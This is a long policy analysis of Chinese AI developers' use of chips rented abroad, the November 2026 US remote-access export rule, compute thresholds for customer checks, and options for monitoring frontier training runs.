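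Knowing how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad doesn't help much in estimating how much they train there, because a frontier training run would use so little of it. If they rented a million H100-equivalents and used 95% of them to serve users, the remaining 50,000 could complete a pre-training run the size of V4-Pro's in under six days. Estimates of the total would therefore look the same whether Chinese developers did all of their largest runs abroad or none of them.

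The type of chip is slightly better evidence of training. Blackwells are much more expensive than the chips a company needs for ordinary cloud services, and Chinese companies can't legally buy them at home, so a large Blackwell lease suggests demanding AI work. But Blackwells are also very good at running large models, so that work may not be training. The companies' stated purposes are more useful evidence. INF Tech, ByteDance and Tencent all reportedly wanted chips abroad partly for training or research.

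Research could matter more than final training runs, because it takes more computing power in total and developers can usually do it on smaller clusters at different sites. A company could pre-train its main model on H800s in China and still depend on rented Blackwells to choose its design. Its technical report would probably mention only the H800s.

Some models were almost certainly not trained on chips rented abroad. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own H800s, and Huawei, Meituan and China Telecom used Chinese chips for their large models. The important models for which this is still unknown are Qwen, Doubao and Hunyuan. Aolani was leasing H100s to ByteDance in 2025, which makes it more plausible that ByteDance's 9,600-chip Hopper cluster was in Malaysia, but Aolani alone probably had too few chips to supply it.

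Kimi K3 is the closest to a named case, because of the American government's allegation and the report of Blackwell access through Southeast Asia. Neither account identifies the supplier or separates K3's pre-training from other work, and the cluster Moonshot uses through Alibaba may have been enough for the main run. Moonshot may have needed the foreign chips to build K3, or it may have used them only for the model's post-training and experiments.

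## What did the rules of 2026 change for Chinese companies renting abroad?

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. A new American rule now requires a licence when a foreign data centre gives them more computing power than about 760 H100s. The US government decides on these licences case by case, so the rule could end large rentals or only slow them down, depending on how many licences the government grants.

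### Why renting was legal

American export controls traditionally covered things that crossed a border, such as chips, servers and downloaded software. A customer who rents a chip in Malaysia over a network receives only the results of its calculations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, advised in January 2009 that its rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. It confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The first controls on AI chips came eight years later, so BIS almost certainly wasn't thinking of companies that would rent thousands of them to train a language model.

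Once those controls existed, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy a single H100, but a Singaporean company could buy thousands without one and, under the old advice, rent them all to that subsidiary.

### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting, but the rentals would have stayed legal. In January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, President Trump revoked the executive order that the reporting requirement was based on. The identity checks were based on an older order and could have gone ahead separately, but they apparently stalled too.

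The AI Diffusion Rule of the same month, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dealt mainly with the supply of chips. It would have tightened chip controls and added one on the weights of some advanced closed models. It exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year per recipient, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

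The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by the New York Republican Michael Lawler, would take a more direct approach by extending export controls to remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law as of November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first.

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department began to attach remote-access conditions to some chip licences. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips has to screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant also has to list remote users that are from China or seven other places, or have a parent company there. These conditions could affect only chips that needed a licence, and most of the chips that Chinese companies rented in Southeast Asia did not need one.

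On May 31, BIS issued guidance that Chinese companies need a licence to buy advanced chips even for their operations outside China. Beijing protested, but lawyers regarded the guidance as mostly a clarification of existing rules (Liu 2026, *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The guidance dealt with buying chips, so if anything it gave Chinese companies another reason to rent them.

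The case against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, seems to have hastened the change. In early November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late against the company. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on November 12 that a rule was nearly ready, and it came out four days later. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

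### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect when published on November 19, and the public can comment afterwards. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a recent executive order requires.

The main addition is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A seller now needs a licence to ship chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS still controls the movement of chips, and the section doesn't make renting them remotely an export.

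A subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers indirect access, which should include renting through middlemen such as the company Tencent used to deal with Datasection in Japan. Sellers can't protect themselves by not asking, because "knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable.

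If a data centre buys chips for other customers and, after delivery, starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator also needs a licence for the change. Companies can't avoid this requirement by putting the chips in foreign-made servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

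Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until about February 17, 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a provider that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has all the hardware it needs for a five-year contract.

Sellers and data centres must also investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This requirement is tied to the supply of chips and doesn't apply to cloud providers in general.

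The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media or in online shops. ByteDance could presumably keep using chips rented abroad to recommend TikTok videos. But many of the same chips can train language models, so a provider that relies on this exemption has to know who its customer is and what the customer is using the chips for.

A separate requirement covers five countries where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending advanced chips there now requires a licence, whoever will use them, unless they are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. The table shows how the two requirements work together.

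| Data centre | New licence just to receive chips? | Licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| American company's, in Malaysia | No, but the seller has to report the shipment | Yes |
| Singaporean company's, in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company's, in Japan | No | Yes |
| Any company's, in the United States | No | Apparently not |

The exemption for American companies may leave them owning a larger share of Southeast Asia's computing power, just as it becomes harder for them to rent it to Chinese customers. Oracle can still bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor such as Aolani has to apply.

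The rule seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip sold to one never leaves the country, and BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. ByteDance reportedly rented chips from Oracle in the United States in 2024, and the Remote Access Security Act would give the government power over such deals.

### How large is the threshold?

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

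12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The threshold is also equivalent to roughly 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 5,000 of its much weaker H20s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which each have the same TPP as an H100. Together they add up to about 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold.

A smaller cluster can do the same work given more time. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 760 chips. The table gives similar estimates for other models, assuming the chips work as fast as DeepSeek's did and the model fits on the smaller cluster.

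| Training | Time on 760 H800s |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, official run starting from V3 | 8 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, all stages | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pre-training | 14 months |
| Kimi K3, pre-training (estimated compute) | 2 years and 8 months |

Companies therefore can't pre-train a current frontier model without a licence, because a run on few enough chips to stay below the threshold would take so long that the model would be out of date before it finished. They can still do much of their post-training below the threshold. The smallest foreign lease with a known number of chips, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia, is nearly eight times the threshold, so the rule covers every foreign lease whose size is public.

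Renting 700 H100s at each of ten sites would not keep a Chinese company within the limit for a single large training run. The limit also applies to the total across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Ten sites training one model would have to exchange results constantly, so they would presumably count as linked.

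But the company could run separate experiments at ten unconnected sites. Experiments use more computing power overall than final training runs, so this could be a valuable way round the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the government might count them together, and to consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. It also names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

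### The case for the rule

BIS's best argument for the rule is that it is "a logical extension of existing controls." The government already required a licence to sell a B200 to ByteDance in Malaysia, reasoning that the chip could help China develop AI for military or intelligence work. BIS mentions cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development among the possible uses. If that reasoning is right, it shouldn't matter whether ByteDance owns the chip or leases it for five years.

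By ChinaTalk's estimates, chips rented abroad make up more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies. If a government controls chip sales but ignores rentals, much of its policy's effect depends on whom data centre owners choose to rent to.

Rentals are also easier to stop than smuggling, because the chips are in known buildings and many of their owners want to keep buying from Nvidia.

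Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds and preferred a more selective approach, which case-by-case licensing allows. BIS could, for instance, approve a lease for serving TikTok's users and refuse one for pre-training. It could also refuse nearly every lease, which would make the system work much like the ban they warned against.

### Objections

In the rule, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster objects to these claims, calling them "significant but contestable". Providers that relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 have a good argument that their deals were lawful. The dispute could be expensive for them if the government tries to penalise old contracts, but it doesn't affect the government's power to restrict new shipments.

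Enforcement may be a bigger problem. BIS will have to trace owners through subsidiaries and middlemen in many countries, and find out whether chips bought for one customer now serve another. It has moved slowly on Megaspeed. According to the official timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites the following month. The criminal investigation was still going on in November 2026. BIS couldn't realistically check hundreds of data centres at that pace, although most established providers will probably comply without an inspection because they need access to Nvidia's chips.

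The government may also not want to enforce the rule strictly. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides of the argument. Trump left for Asia on the day the rule came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping there. Licences that officials grant or refuse case by case would be easy to use in trade negotiations.

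Another objection to the rule, probably correct in the long run, is that it will help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would have preferred to rent Nvidia chips. But Huawei can't yet make enough chips for its existing customers, so more demand won't quickly replace the lost capacity. A Chinese developer that loses a foreign cluster in 2027 is more likely to run fewer experiments than to find an equally good cluster at home.

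### How companies and host countries responded

Chinese customers have responded mainly through statements to investors, such as Tencent's warning about its AI business and Alibaba's lower forecast for cloud growth. Neither company has disclosed how much foreign capacity it expects to lose or whether that capacity was for training. Still, listed companies don't like giving investors bad news, so the statements are fairly good evidence that the restrictions matter to these companies.

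Suppliers have also become more cautious. Stan reported that some sellers of Nvidia chips had barred smaller cloud companies from renting to Chinese firms. Nvidia itself limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49%, but a provider with 10,000 H100s could stay within that limit and still give Chinese customers more than six times the computing power that the government's rule allows without a licence.

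Malaysia probably has more to lose than any other host country. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts the figure for data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and reports that projects relying on Chinese demand may be at risk.

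*Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on November 13, before the rule came out, that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. The Megaspeed investigation and the prospect of new controls had already made lenders nervous.

The Malaysian government initially cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had already said it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). After the rule came out, he told operators to comply and asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Malaysia planned to notify 117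 approved projects once it had the official requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

Malaysia had good reason to be polite, because BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

By December, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position conflicts with the rule, which exempts American companies from the new country licences and mostly burdens companies from other countries. Malaysia can admit any investor, but it can't make Nvidia ship chips without an American licence.

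*Sekatan cip AS tidak jejaskan komitmen pelabur ke Malaysia* (Hashim, 2026) reported on December 6 that the restrictions had not affected investors' commitments to Malaysia. That may be true of projects already under way, but it is too early to be sure. Existing services have until February to get licences, and investors can stay committed to a building without knowing which chips will go into it.

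### Beijing's response and its own controls

China objected the day after the rule came out. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but called for talks. Beijing's interests are mixed, since it defends its companies' right to rent Nvidia chips abroad while pressing them to use Chinese chips at home.

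China also proposed its own export controls on October 16, a month before the American rule. They would cover 23 AI technologies, some related to models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas. A Chinese company that wanted to run such a model on rented servers in Malaysia might therefore need permission from Beijing as well as a provider with an American licence. The same could apply to a company that trained a model abroad using restricted Chinese methods for running large clusters.

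The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and simplifies licensing for new open-source exports, so it would affect closed models more than those whose weights anyone can download. It already affects companies before it is final, because exports of the listed technologies require advance registration, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

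Foreign customers could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Beijing would control where a model's weights go but not who uses the model remotely. Washington took a similar approach to chips until November.

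## Can customer checks at cloud providers reach Chinese frontier training?

Customer checks at Western cloud providers would miss most publicly documented Chinese frontier training, which took place on developers' own clusters or on Chinese clouds. The checks could cover the large blocks of new Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Losing those chips would probably slow some developers without stopping them. Chinese developers' reliance on American chips is a better argument for controlling chip sales than for customer checks, which are most useful for preventing companies from getting around those controls.

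### The premise, developer by developer

The table shows whether each of the three parts of the premise holds for each developer, with the strength of the evidence in brackets. Evidence is "strong" if it comes from a developer's own papers or accounts, "moderate" if it comes from credible reports or several indirect signs, and "weak" if the answer is mostly inference.

| Developer | Does it rent chips for training? | From how many providers? | Whose law applies? |
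|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Mostly no (strong) | None known (moderate) | China's (moderate) |
| Huawei | No (strong) | None (strong) | China's (strong) |
| Meituan | Probably not (moderate) | None known (weak) | China's (moderate) |
| China Telecom | No (strong) | None outside its group (strong) | China's (strong) |
| Alibaba | Partly, abroad (moderate) | Unknown (weak) | China's at home, unknown abroad (weak) |
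| ByteDance | Partly, abroad (moderate) | At least two, Oracle and Aolani (moderate) | China's at home; American for Oracle, host country's for Aolani (moderate) |
| Tencent | Perhaps partly, abroad (weak) | At least one, Datasection (moderate) | China's at home, Japan's for Datasection (moderate) |
| Moonshot | Mostly yes (moderate) | Alibaba, perhaps others (moderate) | China's, perhaps others' (moderate) |
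| Zhipu | Mostly yes (strong) | Several (strong) | Probably China's (weak) |
| MiniMax | Mostly yes (moderate) | Alibaba, perhaps others (strong) | Probably China's (moderate) |

OpenAI and Anthropic meet all three conditions. Among the Chinese developers, only ByteDance has a well-reported lease from an American company, and it also has large clusters of its own. Zhipu and MiniMax rent compute in much the same way as OpenAI, but apparently from suppliers an American rule would not cover.

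### Why the checks would miss most of the training

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own chips, so no cloud provider could verify its identity, count its FLOP or cut it off. Even perfect checks at every provider would have made no difference. The same is true of Huawei's Pangu models and probably of Meituan's LongCat 2.0.

Alibaba's Qwen team has a cloud provider, but it belongs to the same group and has no reason to report anything the parent company wants to keep secret. Banks' customer checks work because the bank and the customer have different interests, and a fine would hurt the bank more than losing one account.

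Moonshot's use of Alibaba Cloud looks more like the arrangement Egan and Heim had in mind, with a real customer and a separate provider. But Alibaba Cloud answers to the Chinese government. The remote-access conditions on H200 licences give American officials a little influence over Chinese clouds, though the officials would mostly have to rely on what the company said it had found. The conditions also don't apply to the H800s that Alibaba bought in 2023.

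### What the checks could catch

The best evidence for the premise is the size and quality of the clusters abroad. If SemiAnalysis's forecast was right, ByteDance's largest cluster at Oracle has nearly eight times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus. Chinese companies can't legally buy the Blackwell chips that many of these clusters contain. King points out that licences reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s, while nothing limited how many of the faster Blackwells it could rent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance for companies that can't buy the chips.

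Chinese developers would find this capacity hard to replace. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of Moonshot and other companies, reports that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

The delay in sending data over long distances almost certainly doesn't prevent Chinese companies from using foreign chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts they can because of this delay, but a reader of its article disagreed. During training, the chips have to exchange results quickly with one another, but they don't need to exchange them quickly with computers in China. The developer mainly has to send the training text, and 35 trillion tokens take up roughly 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in a little over a day.

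Even for chips under Western law, the reach of customer checks depends heavily on how legislators define a cloud service. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on the bill that would extend export controls to remote use, finds the Senate version too narrow because it covers only infrastructure as a service, in which customers rent machines and install their own software. A developer could train the same model through platform as a service, in which the provider also manages the training software. IAPS recommends covering both. The House version seems broad enough to include finished software used online, which could give the government power over who may use American AI models. Congress could reasonably want to control remote access to training compute without also controlling who uses those models.

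Enforcement would also be difficult. Egan and Heim foresaw that customers could use shell companies and split training runs, and Tan warns that they could also disguise their location with virtual private networks. The US Government Accountability Office has found that hardware checks already stretch BIS, so most of the vetting would fall to the cloud companies. Some foreign data centres might respond to the rules by buying Chinese chips, although China currently has few to export. Tan suggests limiting the burden by applying strict identity checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and auditing customers that exceed a compute threshold.

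Another argument for customer checks holds even if most Chinese training happens in China. ChinaTalk supports the checks even if the government blocks nobody, because Washington can't judge its export controls without knowing how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Tan adds that American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Washington may therefore be able to learn about Chinese AI from Chinese customers on those clouds, and it would lose that information if it drove them away. This is a good argument for reporting requirements, but it weakens the case for refusing service to the customers they identify.

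### Using rented chips and depending on them

A developer uses rented capacity if it does some of its training there, and depends on it if losing it would make its next model much later, worse or more expensive. Nearly all the public evidence about Chinese companies renting capacity abroad concerns use rather than dependence.

Suppose a developer has 25,000 H100-equivalents at home, rents another 25,000 in Malaysia, and wants to build a model the size of Kimi K3. At 40% utilisation, the chips at home could complete the final pre-training run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 28 days. If that run is a fifth of all the computation needed, as Cunningham suggests it might be, the experiments and other work take another 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Both clusters together could do that work in 56 days, but the home cluster alone would need 111. Losing the Malaysian cluster would therefore delay the model by about eight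 weeks, even if the developer had never planned to do the final run there. The developer could instead keep to its schedule by running half as many experiments, but the model might be worse.

In this example, the developer could train the model without rented chips, but more slowly. The same may be true of ByteDance and Tencent, and Tencent's warning to investors gives this some support.

Paying several times the normal rent can also be evidence that a developer lacks a good alternative. Moonshot allegedly rented servers at such a price, but they were in Qingyang, China, so the deal could show how much it needed Nvidia chips but not whether it needed a foreign cloud.

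A better test may come after February 2027, the deadline for existing foreign data centres to get American licences. If many do not get them, analysts can compare ByteDance and Tencent, which rent abroad, with DeepSeek and Meituan, which appear to train at home. If the gaps between models grow at the first two companies but not at the others, that would suggest the first two depend on compute rented abroad. The comparison would be rough, because there are only four companies and releases slip for many reasons. New deliveries from Huawei could also hide the effect by replacing some of the lost capacity.

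The developers' records would answer the question more directly if they showed how many chip-hours each model took at each site and how many of those were used for experiments. Companies are unlikely to publish this voluntarily. If Moonshot goes ahead with a listing, its prospectus might at least show how much it pays its largest computing suppliers.

### Does reliance on Western chips rescue the argument?

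Most of the leading Chinese developers seem to rely on Nvidia chips for their most important training. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that they rely on Western clouds. A customer check works because somebody other than the developer operates the chips. Supporters of these checks could argue that relying on Nvidia chips is equivalent to relying on Western clouds, since American law applies to the chips wherever they are. But once DeepSeek has an H800 in its own building, the chip's American design doesn't let anyone see what DeepSeek is doing with it.

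Reliance on Western chips is therefore mainly a reason to control their sale. McGuire makes this case in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He assumed what he considered very aggressive production by Huawei: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. He calculated that even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These assumptions match Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 and exceed its forecast for 2026, so his conclusion that Huawei is far behind still holds.

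McGuire also warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Far fewer have arrived, so how Chinese developers would use that many remains unknown.

Sales controls can limit the growth of clusters that no customer check would cover, but they have weaknesses. Smugglers evade them, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total computing power. Cunningham argues that the controls slow Chinese developers and shape their designs without stopping them. Sales controls also do nothing about chips already in China, and they affect hospitals and game studios as well as frontier developers.

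The two policies also support each other, because customer checks can stop companies from getting around sales controls by renting chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives this as the purpose of its November rule. Reliance on Western chips justifies checking customers for that purpose, but it doesn't mean cloud companies can observe Chinese frontier training well in general.

### Efficient training and compute thresholds

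Most proposals for customer checks apply only above a certain amount of training compute, so that providers don't have to check ordinary customers. President Biden's executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The best-documented Chinese models were trained with much less.

| Model | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
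| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10% |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.2–2.4 × 10^25, assuming about 35–38 trillion tokens | 22–24% |

A developer could have trained any of these models on an American cloud without reaching the threshold. Part of the reason is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Cunningham calculates that if LongCat 2.0 used all its parameters for every token, training it on the same text would have taken 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, well over the threshold.

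Some of the strongest American models are below the threshold too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes post-training, so it had not simply moved the computation to a later stage.

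IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models, and that since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures, but the rule it proposes would cover more of its own models.

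A threshold of 10^25 would cover Kimi K3. It might also cover V4-Pro and LongCat 2.0, but their estimates are almost exactly at the threshold and leave out post-training. A provider could measure the total more accurately than outsiders can, but a customer near the threshold could do its post-training elsewhere to stay below it. The lower threshold wouldn't overwhelm providers with reports, since 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take 29 days to reach it, and few customers rent that many.

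Lower thresholds will also go out of date if training keeps getting more efficient. But the largest Chinese runs are growing too. K3 took about seven times as much pre-training compute as V3, which came out a year and a half earlier, and another fourfold increase would bring a Chinese model close to 10^26. McGuire writes that frontier training compute has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. A fixed threshold can therefore still catch the largest runs but miss equally capable models from more efficient developers.

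Kaplan discusses pre-training loss, a measure that depends less on the amount of computing. It shows how well a model predicts text before post-training, so it doesn't capture what the model learns from reinforcement learning. It would also be hard for a cloud provider to use, because the provider can count chip-hours from its billing records but would need the customer's test results to know the loss. The more a model's abilities depend on clever methods, the more information a regulator needs from the developer.

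### What could reach owned and domestic clusters?

A rule that covers DeepSeek's own cluster has to work through the chips, the developer or the Chinese government.

Timing a chip's replies to a server could help to prove where the chip is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Johor could reply to a server in Singapore within that time, but a reply from Beijing would take at least 40 milliseconds.

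The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exporters to build some form of location check into advanced chips. Its supporters want to make smuggling harder, and such checks might have quickly settled the argument over Megaspeed's missing chips. Opponents worry that features for tracking or controlling chips would create security weaknesses and make foreign customers distrust American hardware. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking features in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

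Location checks would do little about older chips that lack the necessary features, and nothing about Huawei's. They also don't show who is using a chip or for what. A Blackwell that ByteDance rents in Malaysia would pass a location check because it is where it is supposed to be. Customer checks could identify ByteDance in that case, but they can't find a chip that has gone missing, so a government concerned about both problems would need both kinds of check.

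Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and other work, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In one of their examples, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They would then cap the share that goes to such research, and they estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year.

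Such a duty would better suit the way Chinese developers work, because it would apply equally to owned and rented chips and cover the experiments that a threshold for single training runs misses. But an auditor has to be able to enter the data centre and inspect the records, and no American law can require DeepSeek to allow that. Washington could make disclosure a condition of selling models in the United States, but this would put little pressure on a developer that publishes its weights, because American companies can run the model without the developer's help.

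**Chinese rules.** Beijing has the legal power over China's domestic clouds that Washington lacks, and some of the necessary rules already exist. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to collect customers' real identities for services such as internet access and online publishing. The 2023 interim rules on generative AI require security assessments and filings for many services offered to the Chinese public. The interim rules don't apply to research a company keeps to itself, and they set no threshold for training compute. A regulator may therefore first examine a model when it is close to release, months after training began.

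China could fairly easily add a requirement that cloud providers report large training runs. Its biggest providers already know who their customers are, and the industry ministry has begun to monitor computing power nationwide. The rule could cover Qwen's and Moonshot's training on Alibaba Cloud, and a matching requirement for developers could cover DeepSeek too. The reports would be of little help to American officials unless the Chinese government shared them, and it would want something in return.

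**An agreement between the governments.** The two countries could agree to limit or disclose large training runs and verify each other's compliance. Larsen and Dean want to use the year gained by their cap to set up a longer-lasting arrangement, and Plan A is one of the two they suggest. It assumes governments can monitor every cluster large enough to be dangerous, which would make it safe to publish improvements in training methods.

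Anthropic's disclosure has made some people doubt that assumption. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argues that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters could soon become dangerous, or may be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's disclosure described most of its models, and Nesov thinks the largest probably took more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that new training methods could cut the compute for such a model from perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^26, which would still require a big cluster.

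For China, the doubts seem justified at the scale of its current models. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could do K3's estimated pre-training in about ten weeks. They would draw around 14 megawatts, a twelfth of the power capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, and could fit in an ordinary data centre that would not stand out in satellite images. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the computing power available to Chinese companies is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, so inspectors could not detect 10,000 missing chips by comparing national totals. Inspectors would need lists of chips by serial number and regular access to the buildings, including those that neither government has declared to be AI data centres.
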